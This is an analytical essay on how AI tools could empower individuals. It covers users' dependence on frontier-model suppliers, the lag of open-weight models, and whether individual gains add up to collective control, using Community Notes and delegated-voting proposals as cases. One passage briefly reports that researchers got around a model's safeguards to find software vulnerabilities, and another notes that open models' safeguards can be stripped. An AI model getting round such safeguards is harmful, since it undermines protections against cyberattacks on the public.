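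But being able to cancel can be valuable even to someone who doesn't enjoy deciding. In a made-up example, an investor earns $1,000 a year alone and would earn $1,100 with an AI. Each year there is a 5% chance that the investor's earnings with the AI fall permanently to $500 a year, perhaps because the AI's owner starts pushing its own products.

**Illustration: expected earnings over ten years**

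| Arrangement | Total |
|---|---|
| The investor decides alone | $10,000 |
| The investor delegates and can never cancel | $9,574 |
| The investor delegates and cancels after one bad year | $10,562 |

Delegating makes sense for the investor only if they can cancel. The right to cancel is worth about $990, close to a tenth of what they would earn alone. Unlike a wish to choose, it keeps its value as AI gets better at the job. If the AI earned $1,500 in its good years, the right would be worth the same, because it pays off only in the bad years.

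The right to cancel loses value if the investor forgets how to invest. If years of delegating had reduced what they could earn alone to $750, the right would be worth about half as much, and at $500 it would be worth nothing, unless they could hire a better AI. The experiments give little reason to expect people to keep up the skill for pleasure.

Researchers could measure whether people appreciate this by offering the same AI adviser under two contracts, one that the customer can cancel any month and one that lasts ten years, and varying the difference in price. They could then repeat the offer to people who had used the adviser for a year. If those customers would pay less for the right to cancel, a follow-up study would need to test whether they trusted the AI more or had stopped believing they could do without it.

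## Dependence on frontier models that toolmakers do not control

An investor who can cancel an AI adviser still depends on whoever owns the model behind it, and so does the company that built the adviser. Few toolmakers could train a suitable model themselves. An AI mediator or fact-checker needs broad general knowledge, which requires a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) or something close to it. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion before it released a model, about a thousand times the cost of the fellowship behind more than 25 reasoning tools. Renting a model requires no upfront investment and the supplier keeps improving it, so a small team will usually rent from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

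Depending on frontier models is awkward when a tool is meant to balance the influence of the companies that make them. For example, a charity might use Anthropic's model Claude to run software that compares AI companies' safety promises with what they do. Anthropic would then set the price of the model the charity uses to scrutinise Anthropic, and might have a copy of the charity's questions.

### What a supplier can change

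Price has been the mildest form of control so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, less than half the price of its previous top model. Subscribers got it at no extra cost for two weeks, after which Anthropic planned to charge them by use. Prices matter most to free tools with many users. If each of the 20 million people who benefit from the fact-checking service asked it one question a week, with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output (invented figures), Fable 5 would cost about $47 million a year, while the service's whole budget was $10 million.

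Usage rules affect some tools far more than others. Separate AI classifiers screen requests to Fable 5, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most of those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic tells users when this happens, which is in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rule would rarely affect a mediator for a planning dispute, but it would constantly affect software that watches for new pathogens, and might do the same to a volunteer who wants to check a Mastodon server for weaknesses. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic says it is worried about developers in authoritarian countries, but the rule also blocks one way for outsiders to build a replacement.

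The supplier's data policy limits what a toolmaker can promise its own users. Anthropic keeps all business traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days to detect attacks, even when customers reach the model through another company's cloud. It says that it won't train on the data, that it logs every time an employee looks at it, and that it deletes nearly all of it after the 30 days. These protections are sensible, but the maker of an AI mediator that interviews residents in private can't promise them that nobody else holds a record, and a tool that reads an institution's confidential files may not be allowed to use the model at all.

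A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new classifier and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. New generations can bring larger changes. For example, Claude's scores for maintaining social boundaries collapsed between versions 3.5 and 4.

Finally, suppliers retire models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Mythos Preview, the model before Fable 5. LLM Reference, an unofficial directory, gives April 2027 as the retirement date on Microsoft's service in its entry *Claude Mythos Preview*. The replacement is usually better and often cheaper, but the toolmaker still has to test everything again, including whether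 a mediator that both sides had come to trust is still fair.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also decide who gets a model at all. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of the large increase in its capabilities, according to the model's April 2026 safety report. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the 11 outside organisations that got access first, to secure their software. Ten are large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the other is the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

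Anthropic had good reason to restrict the model, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Giving defenders a head start fits the principle of differential technological development, and Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. But one company chose which defenders got access, and only later planned a programme to which cybersecurity organisations could apply.

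The general public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, Fable 5, which has the safeguards described above. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts its release with Anthropic's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. On the same day, Anthropic gave its chosen partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. For most toolmakers, then, selective release meant a delay of about two months. That is short, but an early push on a protective tool might gain only about the same amount of time.

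A longer delay would be more worrying, especially if a company kept its best model for itself. Its staff could then forecast, negotiate and lobby with better AI than anyone who wanted to hold it to account. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that leading companies already hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

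The supplier's government can also control access. Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern.

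Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said two weeks of work with Anthropic had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests, which an English council or a residents' group in Berlin has no say in defining.

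Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a toolmaker who had prepared for the switch could have carried on with Opus 4.8. In these cases, no company or government acted against a tool because the tool threatened it. The cases are evidence that suppliers can change or withdraw a model within days, mostly because of safety and capacity. Whether a supplier would do so to protect itself is unknown, though a toolmaker who fears this might avoid subjects that could threaten a supplier in advance.

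### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models remove most of these forms of control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can run them privately, send no data back, and keep a version that its developer can't change or retire. Open-weight models are also cheaper. One long test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither open-weight model got as far as Opus 4.6.

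The main drawback of open-weight models is that they lag behind the best models. To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on a given day and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averages the time between the two dates over many days. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects newer estimates of the lag for particular skills.

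**How far open-weight models trail the best closed models**

| Measured by | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. The estimates also leave out models that companies haven't released.

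How much the lag matters depends on whether the tool faces an opponent. The Habermas Machine worked with technology from 2024 or earlier, so today's open-weight models should be good enough for mediation, and they don't become worse at it when a stronger model appears. But when a tool does face an opponent, a lag of half a year could decide who wins. Software that detects fake residents in a planning consultation has to keep up with the AI that generates them, and a union using an open-weight model may have to negotiate against an employer using a frontier one.

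Open weights also create risks for everyone else. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. People who want protective technology to come first therefore can't assume that every open release helps.

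### Inkling, and what an open model still needs

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, released in July 2026, is an attempt to give customers a model they can make their own. It has 975 billion parameters, and Willison notes that its licence is Apache 2.0, which lets people modify it and use it commercially. Customers can retrain it on their own data through the company's Tinker service and then run the result with any of five hosting companies, or on their own machines. Thinking Machines says plainly that it isn't the strongest model available, open or closed. Its published comparisons suggest that this matters much more for some tools than for others:

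| Test | Inkling | Best other open-weight model tested | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting without web search (ForecastBench, higher is better) | 61.1 | 58.1 (Kimi K2.6) | 61.7 (Grok 4.3) |
| Recalling facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 57.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 77.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp) | 77.1% | 83.4% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 90.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
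| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM-5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |

Inkling roughly equals the closed models at forecasting, although the comparison left out Fable 5 and used a different version of Inkling from the released one. The company trained it on a large set of real questions whose answers had become known, and rewarded it for giving accurate probabilities. A charity could therefore build a forecaster on Inkling and give up little. A fact-checker built on it would lose more, although a model that can search the web doesn't have to remember everything.

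Inkling also illustrates that an open model still leaves people dependent on other companies for chips and training data. Thinking Machines trained it on Nvidia's hardware, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* adds that Nvidia is an investor and that Thinking Machines has reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Google Cloud. The first stage of Inkling's later training used text that other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, had generated. In his 2026 essay, Buterin claims more broadly that developers generally train open models on the outputs of the few leading models or their predecessors. If he is right, limits on distillation could slow open models down.

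The most serious dependence is on a developer's willingness to release the next version. Meta was once a leader in open models, but Ghaffary reports that it has begun to focus more on closed ones, and Axios notes that Thinking Machines may not open its later models either. Nobody can take back the copies of Inkling that people have already downloaded. But if every developer stopped releasing new weights, a six-month lag would grow to eighteen months after a year.

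### Running AI at home

Buterin wants people to run AI on their own devices. According to Unchained, a crypto news outlet, his proposal also includes ways to pay for AI services without handing over personal data and to verify what an AI is doing. Private payments matter because home devices can't run the largest models, so their owners will sometimes want to use one that somebody else hosts.

Memory is the main obstacle. Compressed to four bits (half a byte) per parameter, Inkling needs about 490 gigabytes. It uses only 41 billion of its parameters for each token, which saves computation, but the machine must still hold all of them in memory. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which need about 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression. Even Inkling-Small, whose weights are now available, needs about 140 gigabytes.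 A good laptop has 32 gigabytes, enough for a model such as Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up to the frontier within a year. So someone who runs AI at home might be a few months further behind the frontier than someone using the leading open-weight models. They would also have to maintain the system, which few people have ever been willing to do. Still, a model that matches last year's frontier is good enough to draft an appeal against a parking fine, and running it at home protects privacy much better than a company's promise to delete data after 30 days.

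### Public computers and better contracts

Public computing capacity could spare toolmakers both the rent and the maintenance. Governments have mostly offered it for research, including training new models. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model released a few months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Computing power evidently didn't hold Apertus back. Moonshot, which made Kimi, presumably had better data and training methods, which governments can't buy as easily as chips.

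Governments may therefore do better to run other people's open-weight models than to train their own. A public centre could host the best one and let charities, newspapers and councils use it free or at cost. These users would then depend on the state instead of a company, so software used to investigate a ministry should not run on that ministry's computers. A university or a national audit office would be a safer host.

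A toolmaker that stays with a closed model can ask for a contract that fixes the version for a year, gives long notice before retirement, limits price rises and lets it take its data elsewhere. The EU's Data Act already helps with moving data, because it obliges cloud providers to let customers switch and, from January 2027, will forbid them to charge for it. But a customer who has retrained a closed model usually can't take the retrained model along, whereas an Inkling customer can. A contract also wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order. A charity with a small budget has little bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others, as the members of the Pro-Human AI Coalition could.

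### Whether competing suppliers are enough

Some people will consider concern about this dependence excessive. Newspapers criticise the electricity companies they depend on, and nobody expects them to generate their own power. If several companies sell good models, a toolmaker that is treated badly by one can switch to another.

Toolmakers can choose among several suppliers, but they have fewer options if they need the best model or must plan for government restrictions. In its tests of Inkling, Thinking Machines included closed models from five companies and open-weight models from four more. During the June suspension, users of Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI or Google the same evening. However, a tool that needs the best model for software engineering has no close substitute, since Fable 5 scored 80.0% and the next model 64.6%. Four of the five companies with closed models are American,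 so a European toolmaker might lose access to all four through a single order from Washington, and most of the strong alternatives are Chinese.

Switching to a different model takes a modest but real amount of work. Connecting the tool may take an afternoon, but checking that it still works takes longer. Suppose a mediation tool represents minority views correctly in 90% of cases, and its makers want to be reasonably sure of noticing if a new model lowers this to 85%. They would need about 680 test cases for each model. At ten minutes a case, marking the new model's answers would take one person about three weeks. A council could manage that once a year, but a team of two volunteers might not. Toolmakers can make switching easier by preparing the tests in advance and keeping a second model ready as a backup.

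Similarity between models makes switching easier but less useful. Buterin suspects that the twenty or so available models "really are more like three". If three fact-checkers each miss 10% of false claims independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they learned the same errors from the same data, all three will miss the same one in ten, and a toolmaker who changes supplier will still have those errors. But in *HumanAgencyBench*, companies' models differed widely in how much they left major life decisions to the user. Competition therefore gives toolmakers a choice of how a model treats its users, though they may have less choice about its factual errors.

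The comparison with electricity also leaves out the regulator. Most homes have only one set of wires, and the law protects the newspaper, rather than competition. It generally requires the network to serve every paying customer on published terms, whatever they print. AI companies have no such duty, and an unlimited one would be dangerous, since they need to refuse people who want help with a cyberattack. A narrower duty could let them refuse only for listed dangers and require them to give reasons, notice and a chance to appeal. In June, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block a model only through a transparent and fair process set out in law, and Anthropic's customers could reasonably ask it for similar protection.

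## Whether empowered individuals add up to collective control

Even if every toolmaker had a reliable supplier and everyone had an excellent AI adviser, people might have no more say over their employers and governments than they do now. The daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed felt more able to shape their own lives, but generally not the institutions around them. Collective control is a population's power to act together to direct and correct its institutions. Individual gains may not add up to collective control, because people can use those gains against one another, leave the common effort to someone else, or all make the same mistake.

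### Two litigants with better lawyers

Suppose a homeowner and a builder go to court over who should get a $10,000 deposit for an unfinished garage, and each has an even chance of winning. A better AI lawyer costs $500. If only one side buys it, that side's chance rises to 70%, which is worth an extra $2,000 on average. (These figures are invented.)

**Illustration: what each side gains or loses**

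| | Builder doesn't buy | Builder buys |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner doesn't buy | Both: $0 | Homeowner: −$2,000; builder: +$1,500 |
| Homeowner buys | Homeowner: +$1,500; builder: −$2,000 | Both: −$500 |

The homeowner and the builder are each better off buying, whatever the other does. So both buy, and each has an even chance again but is $500 poorer.

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl) found much the same pattern with human lawyers in 814 pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. In each dispute, an arbitrator had to pick one side's offer. The towns won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer and 45% when both did, but 71% when only the town had one and 19% when only the union did. Over the years, nearly every town and union came to hire a lawyer. Each side chose whether to hire one,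 so some of the difference may reflect stronger cases. Lawyers may also have helped in the early years by talking their clients out of unreasonable offers.

Getting a lawyer does change the balance when the other side already has one. In the same figures, a union without a lawyer won only 29% of its cases against an employer who had one, but 55% when it had its own. AI could do something similar for people who have never been able to afford legal help. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that more than 70% of defendants in American debt collection suits lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) also predicts that cheap early advice will help people whose opponents can better afford a lawsuit.

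Early results are discouraging, and suggest that AI has so far done more to get people into court than to help them win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million American federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law than others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the people who filed them won no more often. People with weak cases may be more likely to use AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI hurt anyone's chances.

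A lower price would also reduce the waste. If the AI lawyer cost $50, the homeowner and the builder would each lose only $50. Curl and colleagues doubt that the savings would last, because each side would buy more legal work to stay ahead. They point to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, but lawyers could respond by demanding more of them or by burying the useful ones among many others. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on how computers affected total costs is limited. Some legal work, such as estate planning, usually has no opponent, so savings there should last. Abramowicz (2026) is more hopeful about lawsuits too, and suggests that courts could use cheaper legal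 work to let more cases reach a verdict.

Lobbying and planning disputes have the same structure as the lawsuit. If residents and a developer both use AI to write better objections and replies, the council has more to read and may well make the same decision it would have made without AI.

### Olson's argument about large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group tend to do too little for a shared goal, unlike litigants, who do too much because each side gains by outdoing the other. People are tempted to leave a political campaign to others, just as they are tempted to let others pay for a fact-checking service, so self-interested people won't contribute even if they all want the same thing and agree on how to get it.

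Suppose a proposed tax on AI profits would give a million people $500 each, and three companies would pay equal shares of the $500 million. A day of campaigning costs a citizen $150 in lost wages and raises the tax's chance of passing by one in a million, which is worth a twentieth of a cent to that citizen. A company that could lower the chance by one percentage point with $1 million of lobbying would save about $1.67 million in tax on average. The companies therefore lobby and the citizens stay at home, although the two groups have the same total amount at stake. If an AI assistant cut the citizen's day of work to a minute, worth about 30 cents in wages, campaigning would still cost the citizen about 600 times the expected benefit.

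Olson allowed two main exceptions for large groups. A group can force its members to contribute, as a state does with taxes, or it can offer something that only contributors get. He concluded that most unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive, and that big lobbies owe their power largely to other services they provide. AI could be one such service. A tenants' union could give each member an AI adviser on leases and repairs and use the subscriptions to fund its campaigns, so that people who joined for the adviser would also support the common cause.

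The political economist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In that form it is too strong, since people vote, march and give to charity. Olson accepted that altruists might act together, but thought this rarely mattered in practice. His argument is more useful for explaining why three companies usually organise faster than a million citizens than for predicting that the citizens will do nothing.

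### When everyone asks the same model

Groups can judge better than their members if the members make different mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 98%

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. If all of them follow one AI model instead, the majority is right only as often as the model. With a model that is right 80% of the time, every voter becomes a better judge and the group becomes a worse one.

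**Illustration: 101 voters and a model that is right 80% of the time**

| Voters who follow the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 30 | 81% |
| All 101 | 80% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time 30 people follow the model, because they vote as a bloc and the others rarely outvote them when the model is wrong. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments showed that people sometimes follow AI this closely.

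The calculation makes the world before AI look better than it was, since voters who read the same newspaper were never independent. A model that was right 99% of the time would also beat the independent crowd. Many political questions are about what people want, so they have no right answer. But a shared model could still matter by nudging millions of people towards the same view of what they should want.

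Rights for individual users may not solve this. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that rules based on transparency and redress for each person deal poorly with effects that appear only in the aggregate. A voter who successfully challenges a misleading answer does not correct it for the million other people who saw it. It would help more if people wrote down their own view before consulting AI, or if they used models that make different mistakes.

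### What people can withhold

People who act together still need leverage. Ordinary people had it because they could withhold their labor, taxes and military service. If a strike costs a company $1 million a day in lost output and saves it $200,000 in wages, the company has a strong reason to settle. If AI could make up 90% of that output at little cost, the company would lose only $100,000 a day and still save the $200,000, so it would gain by letting the strike go on.

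In Kulveit and colleagues' account, states also depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. Most citizens pay their taxes without being forced, and revolt has been the last resort. AI could weaken these checks by replacing those people and by helping governments predict protests and stop them early. Kulveit and colleagues write that the need for educated citizens with legal rights helped turn even autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

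No empowerment tool seems able to replace the leverage people have when others need their work. Workers might use a coordination tool to organise a strike overnight, but the tool can't make their employer need them. Voters can still remove a government, as long as the people or machines responsible for enforcing the result do so. Shareholders can vote too, but most people own few shares. Workers can refuse to let AI companies train on their records, as Meta's employees tried to, though this gives them less leverage once the companies have enough data from elsewhere.

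The closest substitute proposed so far is Buterin's idea of AI chips that need weekly international permission to run. The signers could withhold that permission, which would create a source of leverage to replace the one that no longer existed naturally. Ordinary people would gain leverage from it only if the signers were accountable to them, and someone would have to build the requirement into the chips while governments could still insist on it.

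### Cheaper organizing and monitoring

Individual gains can add up when AI makes a shared benefit cheap enough for one person to pay for. Suppose a council overpays its contractors by $200,000 a year, which costs each of the town's 10,000 households $20. An accountant would charge $5,000 to review the contracts, which no household would pay alone. If AI could do the work for $10, any household that expected the review to stop the overpayments would gain by paying the whole bill. Olson's problem disappears in this case because no household needs its neighbours to contribute.

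AI can also make it easier to follow up on past concerns and promises. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes work on systems that track a community's concerns and unresolved disputes over time and help people see how a decision was made. Such systems could help a campaign with two volunteers keep track of what an official promised three years ago, which used to require paid staff.

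But exposing the overpayment doesn't stop it. The residents still need an auditor, a court or an election that the council fears. The council can also use AI to produce a plausible defence of every contract, which would put the two sides back in the position of the homeowner and the builder.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system of corrections on X, is the best working example of individual contributions adding up to collective control. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The result takes effect automatically, unlike the statements the Habermas Machine produced.

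The rule works by separating a note's quality from its political appeal. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings in a formula like this:

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + (*v* × *s*)

Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, *s* is the note's slant, and *h* is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X shows the note if *h* is high enough. The algorithm uses no information about politics. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, and Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that these viewpoints closely match the divide between left and right.

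Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Note A is helpful according to 90% of the left-leaning people but only 10% of the right-leaning people, while 70% of each group find note B helpful. A simple count would favour note A, by 74% to 70%. The algorithm attributes most of A's support to its slant and scores it at roughly 50%, so B wins, and a majority can't push a note through by numbers alone.

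Community Notes seem to work where they appear. One study cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that people reposted a misleading post 46% less after it received a note. Another found that spread fell by 62% on average and the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled. In a third, reviewers judged 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate. However, many notes are never published, because too few people rate them or raters from the two sides don't agree. Published notes often appear after most people have seen the post.

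AI has made Community Notes on X faster and more numerous. Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that propose notes, while people still rate them. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes each day. The largest of these programs, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, where Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes X showed while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes its own notes when the first few ratings are bad. When it and another writer both proposed a note that stayed up, it was first 60% of the time.

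Li and Bakker at MIT ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by people on the same posts. After adjusting for differences between raters and notes, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, apparently because the AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings. Raters were also more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, often because it had corrected a joke.

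The volunteers still decide which notes appear, but they increasingly choose among drafts from one source. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but some may have stopped bothering to write. The rating rule is good at catching errors that only one side believes, but it can't catch a mistake that both sides find convincing. A program that writes half the notes could repeat such a mistake many times. SpaceXAI makes Grok, the model behind the Community Writer, so the same company supplies the most notes and runs the system for rating them. It has published the code and the rating data, so outsiders can check how the system works.

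In February 2026 X went further and had Grok draft notes that contributors then improve through ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) warns that with any such expansion, the notes will stay credible only if people still judge what is helpful.

Community Notes gives its contributors the power to attach corrections to posts, including those by politicians and the owner of X, without an executive's approval. But they can't change what X recommends or who may post, and X could end the programme at any time.

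### One Person, One Bot

A much more ambitious proposal, from Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025), would give each citizen an AI agent that knows their political views and votes on every law for them. The citizen could decide how much freedom to give the agent and step in to vote personally. Lavi hopes this would make direct democracy possible in large countries, where nobody has time to study every bill.

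This would partly answer Olson. A voter has little reason to spend a weekend reading a tax bill because one vote almost never decides the result, but an agent could read it for a few cents. The same arrangement would also keep representatives from trading away what their voters want between elections.

Lavi warns that agents that learn from online media could pick up misinformation or swing quickly towards extremes, so the most important laws would need stronger protection, as a constitution provides. Another objection is that the agents would hold a record of everyone's politics. Lavi replies that banks and armies manage to keep secrets online, and that people care less than they used to about hiding their views. But a main purpose of the secret ballot is to stop people from selling their votes or being bullied into them, which Lavi overlooks. An employer who could demand to see a worker's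 agent would know how that worker votes on everything.

Shared errors would be harder to notice than leaks. Suppose 49% of citizens support a bill, and all their agents run on the same model. If the model misreads the views of 2% of the people on each side, the errors nearly cancel and the bill still fails. If it misreads 2% of opponents and no supporters, measured support rises to 50.02% and the bill passes. Whoever trained the model could cause this deliberately, and few citizens would check how their agent had voted on the 400th bill of the year.

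Lavi considers power the most serious obstacle. Leaders would have to build the system and then give up authority to it, which leaders seldom do. Lavi's answer, a version of Pascal's wager, is that a slim chance of success is better than none and that nobody can adopt a system that doesn't exist. That is a fair reason to run experiments, perhaps in a club or a housing cooperative where a bad result is easy to undo, but it doesn't explain why a government that no longer needed its citizens would obey their agents.

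### When individual gains become collective control

Better AI for individuals is most likely to increase collective control when it mainly helps the weaker side, or when rules stop both sides from spending their gains on fighting each other. People also need a reason to take part even if others don't, such as a private benefit or the little effort required. They should form their judgements separately, and losers should be able to check how those judgements are combined. The method of combining them can matter as much as the technology. Pournaras and colleagues report that fairer voting methods in the Swiss city of Aarau produced more winners and represented more voters.

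Finally, the result has to bind somebody who would rather ignore it. Community Notes meets most of the other conditions, but it binds X only while X agrees. A referendum or a court order is stronger because it doesn't need the losing side's permission, though officials still have to enforce it.

Software can help with everything except this last condition, which has to come from law, ownership or something that people can refuse to provide. Many people still have leverage because of what they can refuse to provide, and they can use it to obtain rights that might outlast it. A union that can stop a factory this year could ask for a pay rise, or for a permanent ownership stake and a vote on further automation. The pay rise would be easier to win but worth little to members whose jobs disappeared in five years, when a strike might no longer stop the factory.
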